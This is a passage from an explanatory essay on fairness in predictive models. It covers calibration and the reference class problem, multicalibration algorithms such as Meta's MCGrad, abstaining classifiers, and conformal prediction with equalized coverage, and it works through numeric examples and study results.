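Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her risk is 80% if we think of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. This is the reference class problem, an old puzzle in probability theory about which of a person's many groups gives the right probability for that person. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group to use for her, and Hu finds no argument in the literature that it is.

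Calibration in every possible group would avoid the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve it. The people who score 0.8 and turn out to have the outcome are themselves a group, and 0.8 is wrong for that group because all of them have the outcome. The same argument applies to any score other than 0 or 1. Nobody could pick out such a group in advance, and some methods aim for calibration in a large but limited collection of groups. Hu regards these methods as progress, but not as a guarantee that two people's scores mean the same thing.

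A defender of calibration could say that scores only have to mean the same on average for women and for men. Hu replies that this is little comfort to the people who receive the scores. She uses an example from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, in which an insurer gives drivers with good credit a 5% accident risk and drivers with bad credit a 10% risk. Among young drivers the true risk is 3.75% whatever their credit. Among old drivers it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. The scores are not calibrated by age, but Eva considers them fair to both age groups because the errors cancel out. An old driver with good credit might still object to getting the same score as a riskier young driver. Young drivers with bad credit also have a complaint, since their score is twice that of young drivers with good credit, even though credit is unrelated to their risk.

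Hu's objection shows that calibration within a group can't determine what an individual's score means. It also weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' practical argument that calibration removes a decision-maker's incentive to consider the group. In Hu's table the score is calibrated by race, but a judge who knows two women are both 20 still learns something from their race, because the risk is 70% for the white woman and 60% for the Black woman. Hu doesn't rule out other reasons for wanting calibration, and her objection applies equally to other group statistics used to draw conclusions about individuals.

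### Cases where miscalibration seems fair

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, approaches the question through hiring. A committee considers 500 men and 500 women for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee judges 90% of applicants correctly, whether they are men or women and whether they are qualified or not. Its decisions look like this:

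| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants it approves | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants it approves | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often look for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. They would find none here, because the committee would make the same decision under either name. Yet its approval means something very different for a man than for a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would not call the committee biased, and so don't believe that fairness in hiring requires calibration.

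Suppose the committee then gives every man a bonus and therefore approves 95% of the qualified men and 20% of the unqualified men. About 73% of the approved men are now qualified, still far more than the 27% of approved women who are qualified. If unequal calibration were unfair in itself, the men could complain of bias against them even though they receive a bonus for being men.

Lippert-Rasmussen then asks why a court should be any different from an employer. If a computer and a committee made the same decision about every applicant, it would be strange to call only one of them unfair. He doesn't think it matters that a court is part of the state, or that it hands out punishments rather than jobs. He also uses an argument by the philosopher Robert Long to challenge the idea that fairness requires calibration. Long says that a Black defendant can't complain about unequal false positive rates,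 because COMPAS would have given him the same score if he had been white and otherwise the same. By the same reasoning, an unqualified man can't complain about the committee's lack of calibration, because his 10% chance of approval would have been the same if he had been a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen tentatively concludes that a lack of calibration isn't unfair if it only reflects different base rates.

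However, the committee gives a yes or a no, not a probability. If it had to state the probability that an approved applicant is qualified, the accurate answers would be 84% for a man and 27% for a woman, and it would have to consider the applicant's sex to give them. Researchers who swapped the names would then see the probability change. The example is therefore good evidence that fair decisions can have unequal precision across groups, but weaker evidence that a stated probability can be fair while being wrong for one group.

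Loi and Heitz (2022) conclude in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use the score. They count a practice as unfair if it is wrongful discrimination, which generally means that it treats people worse because of their social group and that such acts leave the group worse off.

In one of their cases, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates the probability p that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1 to them, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. On average, watching is worth

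p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so they should watch when p is above 0.5. If all values of p are equally common, a person with accurate scores gains 0.25 per film offered. Suppose the scores are accurate for women but 0.2 too high for men. Bob will also watch films that he has only a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, and his average gain falls to 0.21. The service discriminates against him.

Equal error rates might not help. Men and women could make the same number of mistakes, but the men might mistakenly watch films they have a 10% chance of enjoying, while the women mistakenly watch films they have a 40% chance of enjoying. Each mistake would then leave the men worse off by 0.8 on average and the women by only 0.2.

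In their other case, a judge decides on parole using a label of high or low risk. The label's error rates are equal for men and women, but the base rates differ, so the label can't also be calibrated. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner whom the judge wrongly refuses to release. Men and women who would not reoffend then face the same expected harm, so the judge doesn't discriminate.

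This result depends on which people we average the harm over. If the base rates are 0.5 for men and 0.2 for women and both false positive rates are 10%, the judge wrongly refuses parole to 5% of all the men and 8% of all the women. In a later version of *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz acknowledge a hidden assumption, correct their formula for expected utility and prove their main thesis without that assumption.

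The parole case is also compatible with calibrated probabilities. Loi and Heitz suggest that the judge's label could come from a calibrated score with different thresholds for men and women. The probabilities would remain accurate, and only the rule for turning them into decisions would change.

### Calibrated and still discriminatory

Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness, even if fairness sometimes requires it. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people because of where they live. A bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants could score everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. The scores would be calibrated within each racial group as long as people of different races in the same neighbourhood repay at similar rates.

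Here is an example with 100 Black and 100 white applicants:

| Neighbourhood | Score | Black applicants who would repay | White applicants who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| South | 0.6 | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of repayment for both races, and a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance. If the bank lends only to people with scores of at least 0.7, it accepts 80 white applicants and 20 Black applicants. Suppose that income and credit history would have divided the applicants of each race in the South into two halves, one with a 90% chance of repaying and the other with a 30% chance. The bank has then turned away 40 Black applicants who were better risks than the average applicant in the North. An auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the low resolution of the scores.

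A decision-maker can also discriminate by ignoring information about the group it favours. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a tool for deciding which defendants to release before trial. If the tool groups riskier white defendants with safer ones and gives them all the group's average score, the riskier ones can go free while Black defendants with the same risk stay in jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no evidence that any organisation has done this on purpose, but an inexperienced designer can produce similar effects by leaving out an important predictor.

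Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone. The scores will usually be calibrated, but they call this "largely incidental" to the policy's moral appeal. They care that people with similar risks receive similar treatment.

### Statistical criteria as evidence

Fleisher thinks it is a mistake to look for a criterion that fairness always requires. In one of his cases, a city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Missing a house could poison a child, and treatment is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 goes with a higher chance of lead paint for them than for white homeowners, but nobody has been wronged. He also considers a college that adjusts its scores to make up for past injustice, so that a 7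 goes with a lower chance of graduating for a Black applicant than for a white one. He regards this as fair, though he grants that affirmative action is controversial.

In both examples, the score partly expresses a policy. The college could have kept accurate probabilities and used different thresholds, much like the judge in the parole case. Fleisher's cases show that a system can be fair without every score being calibrated, but they don't settle whether fairness requires calibration when people read the score as a probability.

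Fleisher proposes treating the criteria as evidence. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a guilty person could have worn gloves and an innocent person could own the weapon. Similarly, a difference in calibration or error rates can be a reason to suspect unfairness, but further facts can outweigh it or explain it away. How much it counts depends on what we would expect if the system were fair. For COMPAS, he thinks the unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence of unfairness than calibration is of fairness, since we would expect roughly equal rates in a just system. Raising white defendants' scores until the rates matched would remove this evidence without helping Black defendants.

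Loi and Heitz would say instead that different contexts require different criteria. Fleisher objects that we can find exceptions even within one context. Suppose a school gives grants to pupils who are likely to drop out, and fairness seems to require equal false positive rates. If the school then favours Black pupils to redress past wrongs, the rates will become unequal, but Fleisher would still call the programme fair. We could say that the school's new aim has changed the context, but then we would need a new context for almost every exception.

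Fleisher's account also explains why passing a calibration test is weak evidence of fairness. As he notes, ordinary training often produces scores that are calibrated within groups, so we should expect many unfair systems to pass, including the redlining bank. A failure is usually more informative, because it gives an auditor a reason to find out why the scores are less accurate for one group.

If Fleisher is right, calibration is mainly an epistemic goal, concerned with whether our beliefs fit the facts. We want a 70% risk to mean 70% even when everyone belongs to the same group and no question of unequal treatment arises. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) supports a similar division, arguing that only a system for making decisions can be fair or unfair, because decisions, not predictions, affect people's lives. Beigang, in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive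 and allocative fairness*, separates the moral problem of predictions that are systematically wrong about a group from that of decisions that distribute goods unjustly. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (Lazar and Stone, 2023) likewise holds that predictive models must meet moral standards of their own.

The film service is a good test of these views. It makes no decisions for Bob, but it gives him worse information than it gives Ann because he is a man, and that seems unfair. An epistemic fault can therefore become a moral one when it affects one group and people rely on the scores. Calibrating the scores might not be enough, however, because the service could give Bob the same calibrated score for every film, which wouldn't help him choose.

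## Does calibrating for many groups at once make a model fair?

Suppose that a lender gives every applicant a score of 0.5. The applicants fall into four equally large groups, which in fact repay at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 40% |
| Older | 40% | 60% |

Half of the men repay, and so do half of the women, half of the young applicants and half of the older ones, so the score is calibrated by sex and by age. But it is ten percentage points too low for young men and older women, and ten points too high for young women and older men. An auditor who checked calibration by sex and then by age would miss all four errors. This is a practical form of the reference class problem that Hu raises.

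*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stronger standard called multicalibration. The designer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. The score must then be approximately calibrated in every group. This means that, leaving aside at most a share α of the group, members who receive a score v must have an average chance of the outcome within α of v. The collection can be very large, and could include every group that four recorded characteristics can define, such as women under 30 with a mortgage and no missed payments.

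Multicalibration would rule out the redlining in the previous section, where the bank gave everyone in the South neighbourhood a score of 0.6. If the collection includes groups defined by neighbourhood, income and credit history, the bank has to give about 0.9 to half of those applicants and about 0.3 to the other half. With its threshold of 0.7, it would then accept 60 Black applicants instead of 20, and 90 white applicants instead of 80.

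### How the corrections work

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such a score:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Search for a group in the collection, and a score level within it, where the average score is far from the true frequency.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the size of the gap, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no large gap remains.

In the lender's case, the algorithm raises young men and older women to 0.6 and lowers the other two groups to 0.4.

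With overlapping groups, correcting one can upset another, so it isn't obvious that the procedure ever stops. It does stop, because every correction reduces the squared error. Suppose that the people in some group at some score level have true probabilities that are d higher, on average, than their scores. For a person with true probability p and score s, adding d to the score reduces the squared error by

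(p − s)² − (p − s − d)² = 2d(p − s) − d².

The average of p − s among these people is d, so the average reduction is 2d² − d² = d². If they make up a share w of the population, the Brier score for the whole population falls by wd².

Each of the four corrections in the example lowers the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so together they reduce it from 0.25 to 0.24. The original predictions were already calibrated for the population as a whole, so the entire gain comes from better resolution.

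If the algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, the average squared difference between its predictions and the true probabilities is at most 0.25, and it can't fall below zero. If the algorithm only makes corrections that cover at least 1% of the population and close a gap of at least 0.05, each one reduces that average by at least 0.000025. It can therefore make at most 10,000 corrections, however many groups are in the collection.

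This calculation treats the true frequencies as known. In practice the algorithm has to estimate them from a sample, and after many searches some groups will look miscalibrated by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with methods from differential privacy, which restrict how much an analysis can depend on any one person's record. The number of cases needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million would roughly double the cases needed and multiply the running time by a thousand.

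A designer can also start from an existing model instead of from 0.5. To within a small margin that depends on α, the corrected model is at least as accurate as the original, and large changes to the scores are improvements. This is an advantage over the method of Pleiss and colleagues, which equalises errors by making the better predictions worse.

### When ordinary training is enough

Since these corrections reduce the squared error, a model trained to minimise that error might not need them. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, study what happens when a designer minimises the average penalty and imposes no fairness condition. They compare the resulting model with an ideal score, which gives the true frequency of the outcome for every combination of features and group. If the model's expected Brier score is worse than the ideal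 by e, then

calibration gap ≤ 4√e.

The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the true frequency among members of the same group with that score. If e is 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.04. The limit for a single group that makes up a tenth of the population is about 0.06, so the guarantee is weaker for minorities.

The guarantee is of little use if the model can't get close to the ideal. With Hedden's unlabelled coins, for example, a model whose inputs don't include each person's room can do no better than give everyone the average chance of heads, even with more data about the same features. That average is too high for room A and too low for room B.

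Liu and colleagues also show that making a model more accurate tends to move it away from equalized odds when base rates differ. Suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and even the ideal score leaves half of the variance in outcomes unexplained. Each group's average ideal score among people with a given outcome must then differ from the average for everyone with that outcome by at least 0.075, on average across groups and outcomes. A model whose scores are close to the ideal will have most of this gap too.

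The researchers tested these results on a dataset of 48,842 people, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by race and by gender, even when the model could not use either characteristic directly, and also for combinations of the two. As the researchers added training data, knowing a person's group added less and less information about the outcome beyond what the score already gave. But the gap in average scores between people in different groups who had the same outcome did not shrink.

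These findings support Fleisher's view that passing a calibration test is weak evidence of fairness. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration within groups is a suitable standard of fairness only where we would expect ordinary machine learning with enough data to be fair.

Their theorem needs a model that is close to the ideal. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement for neural networks, which are built from many simple connected units. Suppose the best network with n units is miscalibrated for some group that a small network with k units can recognise. Attaching the small network to the large one would correct the miscalibration, so a network with about n + k units must have a noticeably lower squared error than the best one with n. But the squared error can't keep falling by noticeable amounts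 as networks grow. So at all but a limited number of sizes, the best network is already multicalibrated for every group that a network with k units can recognise.

The guarantee can still fail for many network sizes, up to about a million if k is 100 and the average error must stay below 0.1 in groups that make up a tenth of the population. The theorem also concerns the best possible network of a given size, which training may not find. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks".

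A simulation in Ye and Li (2026), *Multicalibration Boosting*, shows that a model can be more accurate overall but worse for particular groups. Ye and Li compared a linear model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on an invented population with two genders and two ethnicities. The forest was often more accurate overall but could have larger average errors within groups. One reason is that fitting a linear model with an indicator for each group makes its errors average zero within that group on the training data. When they removed the indicators, the linear model's errors within groups grew.

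Correcting a model after training can therefore still be useful, but it has drawbacks. Ye and Li find that corrections that go on too long start to fit chance patterns in the sample and make predictions worse. The corrections also need data that could otherwise have helped to train the model. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which, on some tasks, ordinary calibration methods that ignore groups produced better multicalibration than setting data aside for group corrections.

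### Multicalibration in use

The largest reported use of multicalibration is at Meta, which owns Facebook. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs no list of groups. An engineer chooses the features, such as age and country, and the system uses them to search for groups whose scores are wrong.

MCGrad does this by treating the existing model's score as one more feature. It fits a sequence of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones. For example, a tree might raise scores between 0.4 and 0.5 for young users in one country, where those scores are too low. These corrections may create new errors, so MCGrad runs further rounds with the updated score as a feature. It stops when another round no longer improves predictions on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

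Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, using a measure based on the group with the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that ignores groups. It outperformed every competing method on 10 of the 11 datasets. When they measured only a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad performed best on five datasets. Its average improvement on those groups was 54%, compared with 51% for a competing method that was given the list. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while the original algorithm took about 5,000.

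Hundreds of models at Meta use MCGrad, which makes more than a million predictions per second. In live tests, it beat the existing calibration method on 24 of 27 models. On another platform, it improved the logarithmic score of 89% of 120 models and the overall calibration of 86%. These results show that multicalibration can be practical and improve predictions, but they are averages over all users and don't measure how much any particular group gained.

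Theorists have begun to explain this success. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that, under certain conditions, the multicalibration error on the training data shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. Their experiments confirm that the procedure has to stop early to work well on new data.

Choosing features in advance may not be possible when the inputs are text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for miscalibrated regions without predefined groups. Their method learns to place cases with similar errors near each other, then averages neighbours' errors. It penalises neighbourhoods with too few cases, because otherwise it could isolate each case and treat chance variation as a pattern.

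In one test, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters. The scores were too high in one cluster, too low in another and correct in the third. The errors cancelled out, so the scores looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They then studied 12 language models on four sets of test questions. They often found hidden regions of over- and underconfidence, though some models were wrong in much the same way throughout. These regions are kinds of question, not groups of people, so someone would still have to work out whether the errors put any social group at a disadvantage.

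### Who chooses the groups?

Tax and colleagues report that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups a model should protect. MCGrad makes this task easier, but engineers still have to think about it because MCGrad can only use the features it is given. If a lender's records contain nothing about disability or anything closely related to it, no algorithm can check whether the scores are accurate for disabled applicants.

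*DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* shows why the choice of groups matters. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, describes how five Black women sued the company over a seniority-based layoff. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in the layoff. The court noted that the company had hired women before 1964, and refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of Black women in particular. A test that checks race and sex separately can also miss unfairness to Black women. Stewart proves that calibration for every combination of race and sex guarantees calibration for each race and each sex, but not the other way round.

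Only a perfect model can be calibrated in every possible group. Stewart proves that allowing small errors barely helps, because one person alone can count as a group. If scores must be within 0.05 of the true frequency in every group, the model must give every borrower who will repay a score of at least 0.95 and every borrower who won't a score of at most 0.05, so it must still be almost perfect.

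Equalized odds is not much better. If it has to hold for every way of dividing people up, the model must give one score to everyone who repays and one score to everyone who does not. It must then either give everyone the same score or separate the two kinds of people perfectly.

Multicalibration avoids this result by covering only groups that are fairly large and that the recorded features can identify before anyone knows the outcome. Both limits are reasonable, since we can't blame a lender for missing a pattern that nobody could have found. But the size limit disadvantages small minorities. If only 100 members of a group receive a certain score, chance alone can easily move their repayment rate by five percentage points, so we can't reliably detect an error of that size.

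The groups that matter can also change. Stewart borrows an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in which a ruler persecutes people born between nine and ten in the morning. The hour of birth would then matter, although hardly any dataset records it. Choosing which groups to calibrate for is therefore partly a political decision, and someone has to revisit it.

### Errors remain unequal

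Even a perfectly chosen collection would not give equal error rates. In the lender's example, suppose each group has 100 people and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0.5. Before the corrections, it accepts everyone, so all four groups have a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero. Afterwards, it accepts all the young men and older women and rejects everyone else. Young men's error rates stay the same, but young women's false positive rate falls to zero and their false negative rate rises to 100%. Both error rates are 40% for men overall and for women overall, so an auditor who looked only at sex would not see the large differences that the corrections created between the combined groups.

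Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept such differences and argue that they need not be unfair. In one example, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecaster was too pessimistic about its sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days those would be. The researchers make a similar point about Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering Ashkenazi patients' estimated risk to equalise false positives would give them worse information about their health.

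These examples are persuasive about forecasts, but a lender also acts on its forecasts. If it rejects a young woman who would have repaid, she bears the harm, and a more accurate score doesn't settle who should bear it.

Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration can preserve the effects of past injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that preferential treatment may be justified where discrimination has lowered a group's wages, and suggest that a designer could apply such treatment to a multicalibrated score. I think this is the best way to use their method. Multicalibration makes a model account for differences within a group that the data could reveal, and people can then debate the decision rule with more accurate information.

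### A long list of corrections

After four corrections, the lender's model is still easy to understand because it fits in a four-entry table. But realistic collections of groups can require thousands of corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove an upper limit on how large the corrected model needs to be, but that limit grows sixteenfold each time the tolerance is halved. MCGrad uses 94 trees per round by default and ran for 35 rounds on one dataset, for a total of 3,290 trees. A person could read any one of these trees, which have at most five endpoints each, but could not work through all of them to check a single score.

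The corrections also depend on one another, because a rule such as "add 0.1 for young men with a score of 0.5" applies to the score left by earlier corrections. To explain someone's final score, the lender would have to say which groups the person belongs to and what the score was at every step. This record would be complete but too long to pass Lipton's strictest test of interpretability.

The list may be more useful to an auditor than to an applicant. The largest corrections show where the original model was most wrong, in understandable terms such as age and sex. An auditor who found that the lender had to raise young men's scores by ten points could ask what the original model had missed. Finding such an error would take more work with MCGrad, because its corrections are spread over many trees and aren't labeled with the groups they affect.

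## Does acting on a model's uncertainty make decisions fairer?

A lender gives two applicants, Carla and Dan, a score of 0.6. Carla resembles 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 600 repaid. Dan resembles only five, of whom three repaid. A 95% confidence interval is a range built to contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. The interval is 57% to 63% for borrowers like Carla and about 15% to 95% for borrowers like Dan, so the lender knows much more about Carla's chances than about Dan's.

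Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. Some borrowers lose their jobs or fall ill in ways the lender's records can't predict, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) divides the epistemic part further, into uncertainty about which model to use, its parameters and the sample. Carla's uncertainty is almost all aleatoric, while Dan's includes a large epistemic part.

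Epistemic uncertainty is often larger for minorities because the data contain fewer of them. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so if a minority makes up 1,000 of 10,000 past borrowers, estimates for it have about three times the margin of error of estimates for the other 9,000. But group size is not the only factor. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) reports that in the COMPAS data, Black defendants and men have higher epistemic uncertainty even though the dataset contains more of them, and attributes this to an imbalance of outcomes within those groups.

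A lender can also have data on many people but little information about each one. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the credit records of 50 million Americans. By a standard measure, credit scores were 7% to 9% worse at separating defaulters from other borrowers among minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely helped, because much of the problem was "thin" files, which cover few loans or few years. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants', and that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half.

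This noise looks aleatoric if we treat the records as fixed, since adding more borrowers with thin files to the data wouldn't remove it. A lender could still reduce it by finding out more about each applicant. Until then, the problem tends to sustain itself, because people who can't get loans don't build up the credit history they need to qualify.

### Models that decline to answer

In selective classification, or abstention, a model answers only when it is confident and passes the other cases to a person. This usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that it can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups.

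One of their examples is a model that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model may learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed yet. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are in this position:

| | Fluid but no tube | Other patients |
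|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 16 of 40 right (40%) | 570 of 600 right (95%) |
| Other predictions | 32 of 60 right (53%) | 210 of 300 right (70%) |
| All predictions | 48 of 100 right (48%) | 780 of 900 right (87%) |

If the model gives only its confident predictions, its overall accuracy rises from 83% to 92%, but its accuracy for the untreated patients falls from 48% to 40%. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would think the change had worked.

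Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy improved on all of them. On a dataset of celebrity photos, the group with the lowest accuracy did worse as the model abstained more, and on three other datasets the results for the worst group were mixed. On the fifth, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, every group improved, but by different amounts. When the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

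To explain this, they give each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A fifty-fifty guess has a margin of zero. Abstention removes the predictions closest to zero on either side, which tends to magnify any existing accuracy gap between groups. For example, if each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the model answers only when its confidence is at least 1, accuracy rises from 84% to 96% in one group, rises only from 60% to 68% in a second, and falls from 40% to 32% in a third.

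This suggests closing the gap between groups before letting the model abstain. When Jones and colleagues trained models to do as well as possible on the worst group, abstention helped all the groups at similar rates. But this kind of training requires knowing the group of each person in the training data.

Better calibration also helps. If 90% confidence means a 90% chance of being right in every group, dropping the less confident predictions can't lower any group's accuracy. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, prove a similar result for models that predict a quantity, such as income. Predictions improve for every group as the model abstains more, if the predicted values and the predicted spread around them are calibrated. The gap between groups can still grow if predictions improve faster for one group.

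Another approach is to abstain from predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones. The system in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) first searches for suspicious patterns in a model's predictions. For example, a model might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with the same degree. If a new case fits such a pattern, the system compares it with similar people from a favoured group, such as white men. If the case still looks unfair and the model is confident, the system passes it to a human reviewer with the reasons. Among the cases the model still decided, this reduced the differences between groups in error rates and in the share of favourable predictions.

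### What happens to the people without an answer?

These experiments measure accuracy among the people who get an answer. In the X-ray example, the model answers for 67% of the other patients but only 40% of the untreated ones. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) studies this unevenness in image classifiers by measuring how far the answering rate of the least-answered group falls below the overall rate. Closing that gap wouldn't be enough to make decisions fair, because a model could answer equally often for two groups and still be wrong more often about one of them.

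When a model abstains, whether that harms someone depends on what happens next. A patient might be better off seeing a specialist than relying on the model, but a loan applicant might wait longer and then depend on the judgment of whichever loan officer gets the file. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people it would rather not serve.

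In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that abstention may break British law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A lender would have to show why it couldn't use a less harmful alternative. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the decision-maker every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones.

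They are less sure that the flag would improve decisions. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues in which most people who overrode a model did no better than chance or favoured those who were already advantaged. A flag could lead to more such overrides, and under-represented groups would get more flags. The legal case for the flag is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes decisions fairer.

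*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a different rule, which abstains only when the data are strong enough to reject both possible answers for a subgroup. This rule doesn't withhold predictions from people merely because their subgroup is small, but some of them will get predictions based on very little evidence.

### Lists that usually contain the right answer

A model can also express uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing how many. Suppose a model guesses people's occupations, and the designer wants lists that contain the right occupation at least 90% of the time:

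1. Set aside 99 people whose occupations are known and whom the model hasn't seen in training.
2. For each person, measure how badly the true occupation fits the model's output, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it.
3. Sort these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff.
4. For each new person, list every occupation whose misfit is no higher than the cutoff.

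The guarantee depends on the new person coming from the same population as the other 99, because their misfit is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true occupation is on the list. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce long lists.

Coverage is the share of lists that contain the right answer, and the guarantee applies only to its average. Coverage could average 90% across a population but be 95% for four-fifths of people and 70% for the rest. *With Malice Toward None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard called equalized coverage, which requires the same coverage in every group. The designer meets it by calculating a separate cutoff for each group.

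Romano and colleagues tried this on 15,656 people, with intervals instead of lists, to predict how much medical care each person would use. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target contained the true value for 92% of non-white people and 87% of white people. Separate cutoffs brought both to 90%, but white people's intervals were then about 15% longer. Romano and colleagues think revealing such a difference is better than hiding it, since a long interval may prompt someone to collect better data.

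*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes an alternative statistical standard to equal coverage. This standard requires equal coverage across groups among people with the same true outcome, much as equalized odds requires equal error rates. The paper finds that the two coverage standards are generally incompatible.

### What people do with the lists

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equalized coverage leads to fair decisions. They recruited 600 people online, and each person answered 50 questions in one of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photo shown for one second, naming an occupation from a short biography, or naming the emotion in a voice recording.

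The researchers randomly divided the participants in each task into four arms of 50. One arm had no help, one saw ordinary conformal lists and one saw lists with equalized coverage. The fourth saw lists from a method that fixes the average length across all cases. All the lists aimed for 90% coverage.

Cresswell and colleagues calculated how much the lists improved the odds of a right answer, compared with no help, for each group of people in the photos, biographies or recordings. They divided the result for the most-helped group by the result for the least-helped. A ratio of 1 means the lists helped every group equally.

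| Task and groups | Help ratio, ordinary lists | Help ratio, equalized coverage | Gap in average list length, ordinary | Gap in average list length, equalized coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Biographies, by sex | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Voices, by sex | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Equalized coverage made the benefit of the lists more uneven between groups in all three tasks. When a model is less accurate for one group, that group's lists must be longer to reach 90% coverage, and longer lists are less useful. With ordinary lists, the odds of recognising an emotion rose by about a third for both women's and men's voices. With equalized coverage, they rose by 43% for women's voices and only 12% for men's. For photos of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 9% lower with equalized coverage than with no list, although a difference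 of that size could be due to chance.

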